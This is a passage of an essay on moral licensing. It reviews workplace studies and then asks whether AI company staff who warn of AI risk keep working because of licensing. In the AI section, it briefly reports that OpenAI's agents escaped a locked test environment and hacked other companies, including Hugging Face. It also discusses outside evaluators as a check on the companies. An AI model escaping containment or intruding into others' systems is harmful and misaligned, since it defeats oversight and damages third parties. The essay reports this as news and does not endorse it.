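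O'Connor and colleagues also describe research by Effron and Miller in which people who advised others not to repeat their mistakes seemed less hypocritical if they had suffered for those mistakes. An admission that exposes the speaker to dismissal or a lawsuit may be convincing for a similar reason. One that brings only sympathy is harder to distinguish from the kind von Neumann had in mind. If confessing relieves guilt, as the study of churchgoers' donations might suggest, the speaker may feel he has dealt with the problem just when others have most reason to watch what he does next.

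## Licensing inside organisations

Employees could excuse a lapse at work with their own good deeds or their employer's. An accountant who has reported a false invoice may feel freer to pad her own expenses. She might also feel freer to do so because her company builds schools, but only if she takes some moral credit for what other people have done.

### Speaking up and then misbehaving

*Speaking up, acting out* (2026) examines ethical voice, or speaking up at work about ethical problems. The researchers surveyed employees from various industries in Taiwan in several waves and collected data from more than one source. Employees who spoke up more reported more moral credits, and those with more credits behaved more unethically. The link between speaking up and misconduct was strongest among employees whose supervisors had expressed more gratitude and who felt less accountable for their actions.

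Both conditions make sense if people were treating speaking up as moral credit that allowed them to behave worse later. A supervisor's thanks confirm that speaking up was a good deed, and people who don't expect to answer for their conduct have less reason to restrain themselves.

But the researchers did not decide who spoke up. Even if repeated surveys show that people spoke up before they misbehaved, something else may have led to both. Imagine a company with a lax department and a strict one, each with 100 employees. People in the lax department see more wrongdoing, so more of them raise concerns. They also have more opportunity to misbehave, and 30 percent later do, compared with 10 percent in the strict department. In both departments, the rate is the same for those who spoke up and those who did not.

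| Department | Spoke up | Of these, later misbehaved | Stayed silent | Of these, later misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 40 | 12 | 60 | 18 |
| Strict | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Both | 50 | 13 (26%) | 150 | 27 (18%) |

A survey of the whole company would find more misconduct among those who spoke up, although speaking up changed nobody's behaviour.

The order of the surveys can also be misleading. In *Investigating the moral compensatory effect of unethical pro-organizational behavior on ethical voice*, Xia, Lu and colleagues studied the opposite sequence, in which employees do something unethical for their company's benefit and then speak up about ethics to make amends. If someone misleads a customer in January, speaks up in February and misleads another customer in March, a survey that starts in February will record only the speaking up and the misconduct in March. Measuring misconduct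 from the start would help with this problem, but not with the problem of the lax department.

Hsiung, Aryee and Hsu (2026), in *Reinforcing the power of a moral self-concept*, link moral credits to more speaking up among employees who help their colleagues. The researchers did not assign moral credits in this study either. Feeling that one has been good was associated with better conduct here, but with worse conduct in the other study.

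The results for gratitude and accountability give the licensing account some support, because a lax department would not by itself explain why those two factors mattered. But supervisors who thank people readily may also be slow to punish them.

None of this shows that speaking up replaces harder action. An employee who reports a fraud and later takes stationery home has still reported the fraud, and she might have done no more about it if she had left the stationery alone. Speaking up can also be more than a token gesture. In *Fulfilling Moral Duty or Prioritizing Moral Image*, Huang, Carnevale and colleagues (2024) say it has "aftershocks" that people must manage in how they see themselves and in their relations with others.

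Good deeds at work may be more likely to license misconduct when people feel forced to do them. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes research by Sam Yam and colleagues on employees in China and the United States who did helpful things beyond their duties. Helping made them feel more entitled only if they did it because of outside pressure, such as fear of criticism or of losing their jobs. That entitlement led to misconduct such as taking office property without permission. If this is right, a company that orders its staff to raise concerns could see more misconduct than one that leaves the choice to them. Much of this evidence also comes from surveys, so it has the same weakness.

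### Borrowing a licence from colleagues

In 2011 Maryam Kouchaki, who studies behaviour in organisations, reported five studies of what she called vicarious moral licensing, in which people feel licensed to act less morally because their group has behaved well. Participants who learned that their group was more moral than similar groups were more willing to describe a job as better suited to white people than to Black people. In another study, participants gave more discriminatory ratings to a Hispanic applicant for a job stereotypically associated with white people after learning that members of their group had chosen a Hispanic applicant in an earlier task.

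Kouchaki found that the group's good deeds led participants to see themselves as more moral, and this change in self-view statistically accounted for their later ratings. People who identified strongly with the group expressed more prejudice. In the last study, she experimentally varied how strongly participants identified with the group, and those who had watched a member of their own group make an unprejudiced hiring decision were more likely to reject a Black man for a job.

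These studies resemble Monin and Miller's hiring experiments. In Xiao and colleagues' large replication, even people's own choice of applicant did not lead to licensing, so we might expect a colleague's choice to matter even less. But a colleague's good deed could have a stronger licensing effect than one's own, because people may feel they have to live up to their own good deeds and not to a colleague's. Vicarious licensing needs a large replication before anyone relies on it to explain behaviour at work.

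### When the employer does the good deed

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested whether an employer's charity affects its workers' honesty. They hired people on Mechanical Turk to transcribe images and paid part of the wage in advance, so that workers could easily take the money and do nothing. Workers could also cheat by reporting readable images as unreadable. Some workers learned that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes, a typical example of corporate social responsibility (a company's efforts to benefit society or the environment).

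The published version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* covers more than 1,500 workers and reports that 24 percent more of them shirked when the employer engaged in corporate social responsibility. An earlier version, with more than 3,000 workers, put the increase at 20 percent. Both figures are relative increases, so if 50 workers in 1,000 would normally shirk, a 24 percent increase would raise that number to 62.

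The increase seems to have depended on how the employer described the donation. Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, point out that the main results were significant only when the employer said it was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". That phrase makes the donation partly the workers' own good deed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people feel licensed by their own good deeds than by their employer's.

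Some workers may also have wondered why the employer didn't give them the money. In a second experiment, List and Momeni cut wages and spent the money on charity. Chicago Booth reports that cheating rose by 25 percent when 5 percent of the wage went to charity, and by 53 percent when 29 percent did. Lower pay is itself a reason to cheat, so these increases may not be due to licensing.

Burbano and Chiles ran a larger experiment with 3,907 people on Mechanical Turk. Workers had to enter information into the contact forms on five interior designers' websites, and could earn bonuses by phoning the designers with survey questions. The researchers secretly owned the websites and phone numbers and made sure nobody answered the calls, so they knew who had skipped the work or invented survey answers.

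Workers were randomly assigned to read that the employer valued honesty and fairness, to read that it gave 5 percent of its profits to the community and the environment, or to read neither message. Half the workers in each group also learned that the employer would check a random 5 percent of the tasks.

| What workers read | Skipped some of the work | Falsely claimed a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 22.0% | 10.7% |
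| Ethical values | 20.4% | 7.6% |
| Charitable giving | 18.8% | 8.7% |
| Warning of checks | 19.8% | 6.9% |
| Ethical values and warning | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Charitable giving and warning | 18.5% | 6.0% |

Misconduct was lower in every group that received a message. Chance could explain some of the differences, but after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics, the charitable message on its own reduced skipped work by about 5 percentage points (p < .05).

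Even the unadjusted figures are evidence against a large licensing effect. The shirking rate was 22.0 percent without the charitable message and 18.8 percent with it, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 7.5 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1. A 24 percent increase, as in List and Momeni's experiment, would have been a rise of about 5.3 points, to 27.3 percent.

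An earlier survey may explain why workers did not take a licence from their employer. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, asked about 200 full-time employees to imagine working for a company that sold glasses. Some read that the company gave a pair to a child in need for every pair it sold. They were no more likely than the others to feel that they themselves were doing good by working there, so they had no good deed of their own to license them. But reading about the donations did change how bad they would feel about lying to the company.

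This depended on whether participants believed in the company's good intentions. Those who did were less likely to say they would lie about their work, and those who did not were more likely to. But participants gave their opinion of the company after answering the questions about lying, so some may have doubted its motives to justify their answers.

### Responsible companies that later misbehave

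In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) studied companies instead of individual workers. They predicted that the moral credits leaders earned from social responsibility would lead them to treat customers, employees and others less ethically. According to Nealon's summary for the University of California, companies that had behaved responsibly were more likely to behave irresponsibly afterwards, especially if their chief executive tried to appear moral.

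*CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* uses Enron to illustrate this pattern. Kenneth Lay, its chief executive, was a leading philanthropist before the company collapsed in one of the largest corporate scandals in American history. But a company with something to hide has reason to buy goodwill, so the misconduct, or the plan for it, may come before the charity. Large companies may also have more charitable programmes and more scandals simply because they do more of everything.

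In *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, Perkins, Liu and colleagues compared companies' social performance with a target based on their own past scores and those of their peers. Companies above the target then did less good or more harm, which looks like licensing, while those below it did more good or less harm, which looks like cleansing.

Chance could produce much the same pattern. A company that usually scores 60 out of 100, as its peers do, might score 66 one year because several things happen to go well. The next year it will probably score about 60 again. That drop would look like licensing even if its managers had never thought about their moral record. Similarly, a company that returned to 60 after an unlucky 54 would appear to be making amends.

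Some results are harder to explain by luck. According to the *Supplementary Document to “Managerial Moral Self-Regulation”*, which covers 7,412 observations, the licensing pattern was weaker in companies where short-term investors owned more of the shares. The researchers argue that such investors leave managers less freedom to act on their feelings. Perkins and colleagues also ran experiments, which avoid the problem of lucky years. They found that a company's good performance improved managers' view of the company and then of themselves, which affected their decisions. The decisions were exercises, though, and had no consequences for anyone outside the experiment.

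### Whether a good employer could license its staff

An employer's good reputation could license employees to misbehave only if they saw the company's record as partly their own. Their sense of credit would also have to outweigh any feeling that they owed a decent employer their honesty. According to press material on Ormiston and Wong's study, reprinted in My Startup World's *New Research Predicts CEOs Most Likely to Engage in Unethical Behaviour*, employees who identify strongly with their leaders may feel licensed in this way. But the study's results are about how companies behaved, so they do not show what employees felt.

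Moral credentials can explain licensing only if the doubtful act also has an innocent interpretation. A researcher at a drug company known for patient safety might leave an awkward result out of a report and assume that she had a sound scientific reason, because careful people work there. The company's reputation would change how she saw her decision, but she would not feel that she had earned the right to do wrong.

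The experiments with online workers measured whether people cheated their employer, so they did not test this kind of case. Someone who shares her company's values may be less likely to cheat it but more willing to cut corners on its behalf. At companies whose products could endanger the public, including AI developers, cutting corners matters more than cheating the employer.

A contrary account is that responsible employers attract and keep more scrupulous people. The evidence on attraction is fairly good. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real data-collection company and told some potential applicants the work would help underprivileged children. Chicago Booth reports that this increased interest in the jobs by 26 percent, almost as much as raising the hourly wage from $11 to $15. The people who took these jobs also worked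 faster and for longer. In *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements*, Burbano (2016) found that people would accept lower pay after learning that an employer was socially responsible.

These experiments measured interest, effort and pay, not honesty. People who want to do good may not be especially scrupulous at work. In Burbano and Chiles' larger experiment, workers who said they volunteered and donated more were 3 percentage points more likely to skip work and 4 points more likely to claim false bonuses. The pattern held when 1,956 of them answered the questions again four months later for what seemed to be a different employer, so they had not simply exaggerated their good deeds to make up for having just cheated. The researchers see this as possible licensing but acknowledge that people who cheat may also lie about how much they give.

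If scrupulous people do prefer responsible employers, that preference could hide a licensing effect. Suppose 10 percent of scrupulous employees and 20 percent of others would normally cut corners. Then 13 percent of staff would cut corners at a responsible company where 70 percent are scrupulous, and 16 percent would at an ordinary company where 40 percent are. If the responsible company's reputation licensed another 3 percent of its staff to cut corners, the two rates would be equal. Comparing companies therefore cannot show whether a good reputation makes the same employees behave better or worse.

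### Holding people accountable afterwards

An employer worried about licensing could hold people accountable for what they do next, however good their record. In *Speaking up, acting out*, the link between speaking up and misconduct was weaker among employees who felt more accountable. But the researchers measured how accountable employees felt and did not try to change it. Conscientious people may feel accountable wherever they work and rarely misbehave, whether or not they speak up, which could explain the weaker link.

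Burbano and Chiles provide better evidence that checks reduce misconduct in general, because they assigned the warning at random. On its own, the warning lowered false bonus claims from 10.7 to 6.9 percent. But workers who received it were less likely to agree that the employer trusted its workers (72.3 percent compared with 78.1 percent). After the warning, the messages about values made little further difference. The experiment cannot show whether checks prevent licensing, because the employer's messages had not caused any.

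Closer supervision could make licensing worse if, as Rotella and colleagues argue, licensing depends on being observed. But their reputation account applies only to observers who saw the good deed, such as a supervisor who has just thanked an employee for raising a concern. Someone who did not see it, and who judges the employee's later conduct by a standard set in advance, has less reason to be lenient.

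This would be a reason to have one person hear concerns and another check what happens afterwards. It is not a good reason to thank people less, since that could discourage them from speaking up, and the evidence that gratitude leads to misconduct is only correlational.

A proper test would randomly assign both the good deed and the accountability. It could require about 5,600 people, like the test of commitment described earlier. If so, even Burbano and Chiles' experiment would have been too small.

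## AI company employees who voice alarm and keep working

During 2026, senior people at the leading AI companies warned the public with growing urgency about the technology they were building, and most of them kept building it. Some critics see this as moral licensing, in which voicing concern makes it easier to continue. Testing that claim requires comparing what these people did after they spoke with what they would have done if they had kept quiet.

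### The July statement

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. A week later, employees of several competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatories. Other counts from that week exceed 1,200 because people kept signing.

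The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They feared that it could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results. They wrote that society might need more time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down by itself, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

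Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They also made no promises of their own, such as to resign, refuse a task, give up pay or name a point at which they would do so. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

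Signing also took little courage at some companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the statement. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, which used LinkedIn for the numbers of employees. Nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed (546 people), compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI (350) and 2 percent at Google and its AI lab DeepMind (199).

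About 96 percent of the three companies' employees had not signed. Some may have disagreed, some may not have heard about it, and some may have thought it too weak.

Those who did sign gave varied reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the statement would help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and he wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody would quit unless others did too, so survival depended on slowing down together. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and that preparing for this would be prudent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said only that a change of pace might be needed and that having the option was obviously good.

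The statement's wording left room for all of these views. Mowshowitz believes the signatories were deliberately vague about the danger, and rightly so, because people could then sign without agreeing on how great it was or whether it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, thought they had played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

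### A resignation and two essays

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the AI industry. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

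Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also described colleagues who see the hazards clearly but keep working because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, but he did not resign. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence.

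On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a slowdown. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the three steps he proposed. Every company building the most advanced models would give independent evaluators the same access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards that limit the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, starting with agreements that suit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

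Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. He said he was acting now because models were increasingly able to build their successors and because there had been a string of safety incidents, some at Anthropic. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly said they agreed. President Donald Trump disagreed, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him blaming "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen".

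Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the government could block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

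Amodei still rejected a halt. He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

### What had changed by December

Anthropic had changed its practices as well as its public statements. In October it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) it promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, but that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

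The company also put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said it would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

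*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for legislation. The company had therefore adopted about a sixth to a quarter of the wait that its chief executive thought everyone should observe.

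Anthropic delayed pretraining but continued the rest of its research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though the company had warned about speed during that year. METR's ability to publish this awkward finding is some evidence that its access was worth having.

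OpenAI had shut down and locked away an unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach, and Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Coverage of Amodei's essays describes no similar delay at Google, Meta or xAI, even though Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

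These reports cover companies and a few prominent people. They do not show how many of the July signatories later resigned, refused work or moved to safety teams. Without those numbers, no one can judge whether signing replaced more demanding action.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

Some critics think the companies do not believe their own warnings. They think executives talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, distract people from more ordinary harms or win regulations that keep out smaller competitors. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

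*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies that many of these people voiced the same fears before they had anything to gain. In 2013, Amodei was discussing whether superintelligence could destroy humanity. He did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said he hoped the organisations developing AI could cooperate on safety. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

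Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Coxon probably gave up millions. O'Callahan, who stayed, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed the July statement because he agreed with it, and that he believes every signatory he knows is sincere.

This evidence is fairly convincing, but it does not rule out moral licensing. Someone who never worried about AI has no guilt to relieve and no need to justify staying. If voicing alarm makes it easier to keep working, it does so mainly for people who are sincerely worried.

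Other critics accept that the fear may be real but object to how the companies respond to it. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, writes that a warning must eventually lead a company to decide what it will do differently. Umoh also points out that most of the limits Amodei proposed in September depended on other companies joining. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning and questions whether the industry should police itself.

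Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy gives these critics some support. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that safer practices are possible and its rivals copy them. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top. He considers it a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

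The critics point to employees who warn about AI and keep working on it, but do not show that the warning is why anyone continues. Stanciuc sees "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which people all believe in the danger but do not believe they can stop alone.

### The case for acting together

Axios describes the trap as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two sides would both do better by cooperating, but each does better for itself by refusing, whatever the other does. Whether the companies are really in one depends on what they want. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for a company with one rival:

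| Outcome | If it values a lead above safety | If it values safety above a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| It continues and the rival slows down | 4 | 2 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down and the rival continues | 0 | 0 |

A company that values a lead above safety should always continue, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A joint statement cannot solve it because learning that the rival is also frightened changes none of the scores, but a law with penalties could.

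A company that values safety above a lead would rather slow down if its rival does, and continue if its rival does not. Suppose it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p:

value of slowing down = 3p

value of continuing = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Slowing down is better when p is more than one half. If each company puts p at 40 percent, both continue, although both would prefer to slow down together. If something raises their estimates to 60 percent, both slow down. The common knowledge that Schulman mentioned could have this effect.

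The July statement may not have raised anyone's confidence that much, since nobody who signed it promised to slow down. Being able to check on a rival should raise it more. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei calling embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. Gyges doubts that METR can do the job because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has.

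A company can slow down a little by itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up about half the lead. The argument that no company can slow down alone therefore applies mainly to longer delays.

### Leaving or staying

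Individual employees face a different choice from their companies. A researcher who resigns or moves from pretraining to safety work does not give a competitor the lead, unless she is very hard to replace. She has to consider what difference her own work makes.

Suppose an alignment researcher believes the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if she stays and 10.1 percent if she leaves. She could find the first figure horrifying and still be right to stay, because resigning would increase the risk. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent therefore doesn't commit him to resigning. This argument is harder to make for someone who works on pretraining, which makes models more capable. That person would have to believe, as Amodei does, that the world is safer with their company ahead.

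Umoh describes the choice as one between "exit" and "voice", terms the economist Albert Hirschman made famous. Staying gives people access and influence, and leaving frees them to speak. Amodei gives an example of influence from inside a company. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

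Coxon's case suggests that people can have influence by leaving, too. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators four days after the resignation, although he may have decided to do so before then. Most people who resign will never have an audience of 100 million, so Coxon's case is weak evidence of what a typical employee could achieve.

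Leaving doesn't end suspicion either. Umoh notes that the longer someone has worked on a technology they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from "retrospective absolution".

Speaking out while employed can also be risky. Suppose a company fires a safety researcher who has discussed her worries with an outside evaluator. She says it fired her for raising concerns, and the company says she broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders may be unable to tell who is right because they cannot see the information in dispute. Whatever the company's reason, her colleagues may decide that it is safer to keep quiet, and anyone who still speaks up is risking a job. Signing a statement that the employer endorsed was a token gesture, but it would be a mistake to treat every warning as one.

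### Whether licensing explains why people stay

Several features of the July statement should favour licensing. Signing was public, and licensing appears strongest when other people are watching. It also demanded little, and some evidence suggests that easy good deeds give people less reason to stay consistent. Working for an AI company is also the sort of doubtful conduct that moral credentials would be expected to excuse, because it has an innocent interpretation and concerns the same issue as the warning. A signatory could reason that a reckless person would not have signed, and could rely on that reasoning every working day without weakening it.

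The publicity argument is weaker than it looks, because a good reputation can excuse a lapse only with people who would otherwise disapprove of it. The people who watch an AI researcher work are mostly other AI researchers, who are unlikely to disapprove of a job they do themselves. Outsiders are more likely to disapprove, but the warnings have given critics such as Karpf and Umoh another reason to question what the companies are doing.

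Any effect would also be small. Suppose that 10 percent of the 1,171 signatories would have taken some costly step within a year if nobody had offered them a statement to sign. Suppose too that signing makes people less willing to act by 0.15 standard deviations, the licensing effect in the largest single replication. If willingness follows a bell curve, the share who act falls from 10 to about 7.6 percent:

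| | Take a costly step | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Without the statement | 117 | 1,054 |
| After signing it | 89 | 1,082 |

The statement would have prevented 28 costly actions, which could matter a great deal if one was another resignation like Coxon's. But licensing would account for only 28 of the 1,082 people who took no costly action. If 30 percent would otherwise have acted, licensing would have stopped about 58 people. To detect the smaller drop, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each of two randomly assigned groups, more than signed the statement.

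Even this calculation holds only if an effect measured minutes after a laboratory task lasts for months. People take a long time to decide whether to leave a job, and they get advice from partners and friends. By November, a signature from July may no longer influence the decision, or the signatory may remember it as a promise to live up to.

There is also no comparison group. As with the imaginary company's letter of protest, employees decided for themselves whether to sign, so the resignation rate among signatories would not show how signing affected whether they resigned.

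Comparing signatories with their own past doesn't help much. Most were already working for AI companies before July, so the statement cannot explain why they took those jobs or stayed until then. Amodei writes that years before he founded Anthropic, he faced the "haunting" question of whether to work on AI at all. After signing in July, he committed the company to outside evaluators in September and to a delay in November. That sequence looks more like moral consistency than licensing, but frightening incidents, political pressure or a famous resignation in those months could have led to the same steps.

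None of the studies of ethical voice or of employers' good deeds tested whether AI researchers who warn of a danger then do less about it.

### Other reasons to stay

Several simpler explanations could account for most of what happened, and they predict different things:

| Why people continue | What should happen if this is the main reason |
|---|---|
| Speaking licenses them | Staff whom researchers randomly invite to speak later take fewer costly steps than other staff |
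| Pay | People leave once they can sell their shares, whether or not they have spoken |
| They believe staying helps | People leave or change teams when they lose their influence |
| Competitive pressure | Companies slow down once they can verify that rivals are slowing down |
| They think the risk is lower or further off | People who give higher estimates of near-term risk are more likely to leave |

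Pay is an obvious possible reason these employees stay. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it joined the stock market on 19 November, and a researcher with valuable shares has a strong reason to stay whether or not she has signed anything. But licensing could still play a part. In most licensing experiments, money tempts people and the good deed makes it easier to take. A researcher could stay for her shares and feel better about it because she had signed. To separate the two effects, a study would have to compare people with similar amounts to lose, only some of whom had the chance to speak.

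Critics may underestimate how much disagreement about the risk explains why employees voice alarm and keep working. Someone could sign the July statement while believing that nobody needed to slow down yet, and continuing to work would be consistent with that belief. The charge of inconsistency fits someone like Gao better because he describes the race as deadly, though he also thinks it will end only if everyone stops together.

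The belief that staying helps is harder to assess because it is convenient. Almost anyone with a good salary can persuade themselves that a worse person would take their place, and they may be right. Being able to name something that would change their mind would distinguish them from someone making excuses.

### Signs of a first step

Nobody can tell from a warning alone whether it will replace action or lead to it. But some warnings make it harder for the speaker to stop there, and easier for others to notice if he does.

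One is a stated condition for leaving or refusing work. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely is a loose condition, because he names no evidence that would convince him and it depends on what he and his colleagues believe. OpenAI's safety policy is more definite. The company pledged that if a system reached a "critical" level of risk, it would pause development until it had better controls. After the Hugging Face breach, several outside experts thought that a system might already have reached that level, and Nolan reported in July that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Even a written condition is weak if the company alone decides when it has been met.

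Setting a date helps because people can otherwise postpone a decision indefinitely without admitting that they have, in effect, made it. Anthropic's delay runs until January, and Amodei said the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. In January, outsiders can ask whether pretraining has begun and what has improved. The July signatories set no dates, so outsiders have no deadline to hold them to.

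A sacrifice already made is better evidence of commitment than a promised one. Coxon gave up his job and probably a fortune. Anthropic gave up time, but it did not obviously lose money by announcing the delay, since its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei did so. Share prices move for many reasons, and a company's shares can rise even as it loses ground to competitors. Still, a sacrifice that brings immediate praise or profit is weaker evidence of commitment than one that doesn't.

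The last sign is that someone has the right to check what the company reports. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Embedded evaluators are meant to fix this. But Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. An evaluator the company invites and can dismiss is a weaker check than one with a legal right to be there.

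| | Condition for stopping | Date | Cost already borne | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | None | None | Little where the employer endorsed it | Nobody |
| Coxon's resignation | Not needed, since he has left | 8 September | His job and probably valuable shares | Anyone |
| Hubinger's reply | None stated | None | Unknown | Nobody |
| Anthropic's delay | Amodei no longer believes safe AI is possible | January | Several weeks by early December | METR, with some redactions |

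The signs are reasonable inferences from the definition of substitution, but nobody has tested how well they predict what people do. Hubinger may have decided privately when he would leave and told only his family. Employees also have good reason to keep such plans quiet if they think speaking openly could get them fired.

They can still make the plan checkable without publishing it. A pretraining researcher could tell two trusted colleagues that she will move to other work if the company starts training its next model before outside evaluators have reported on the current one, and that she will decide by 1 March. Either colleague can then ask her on 2 March what she decided.
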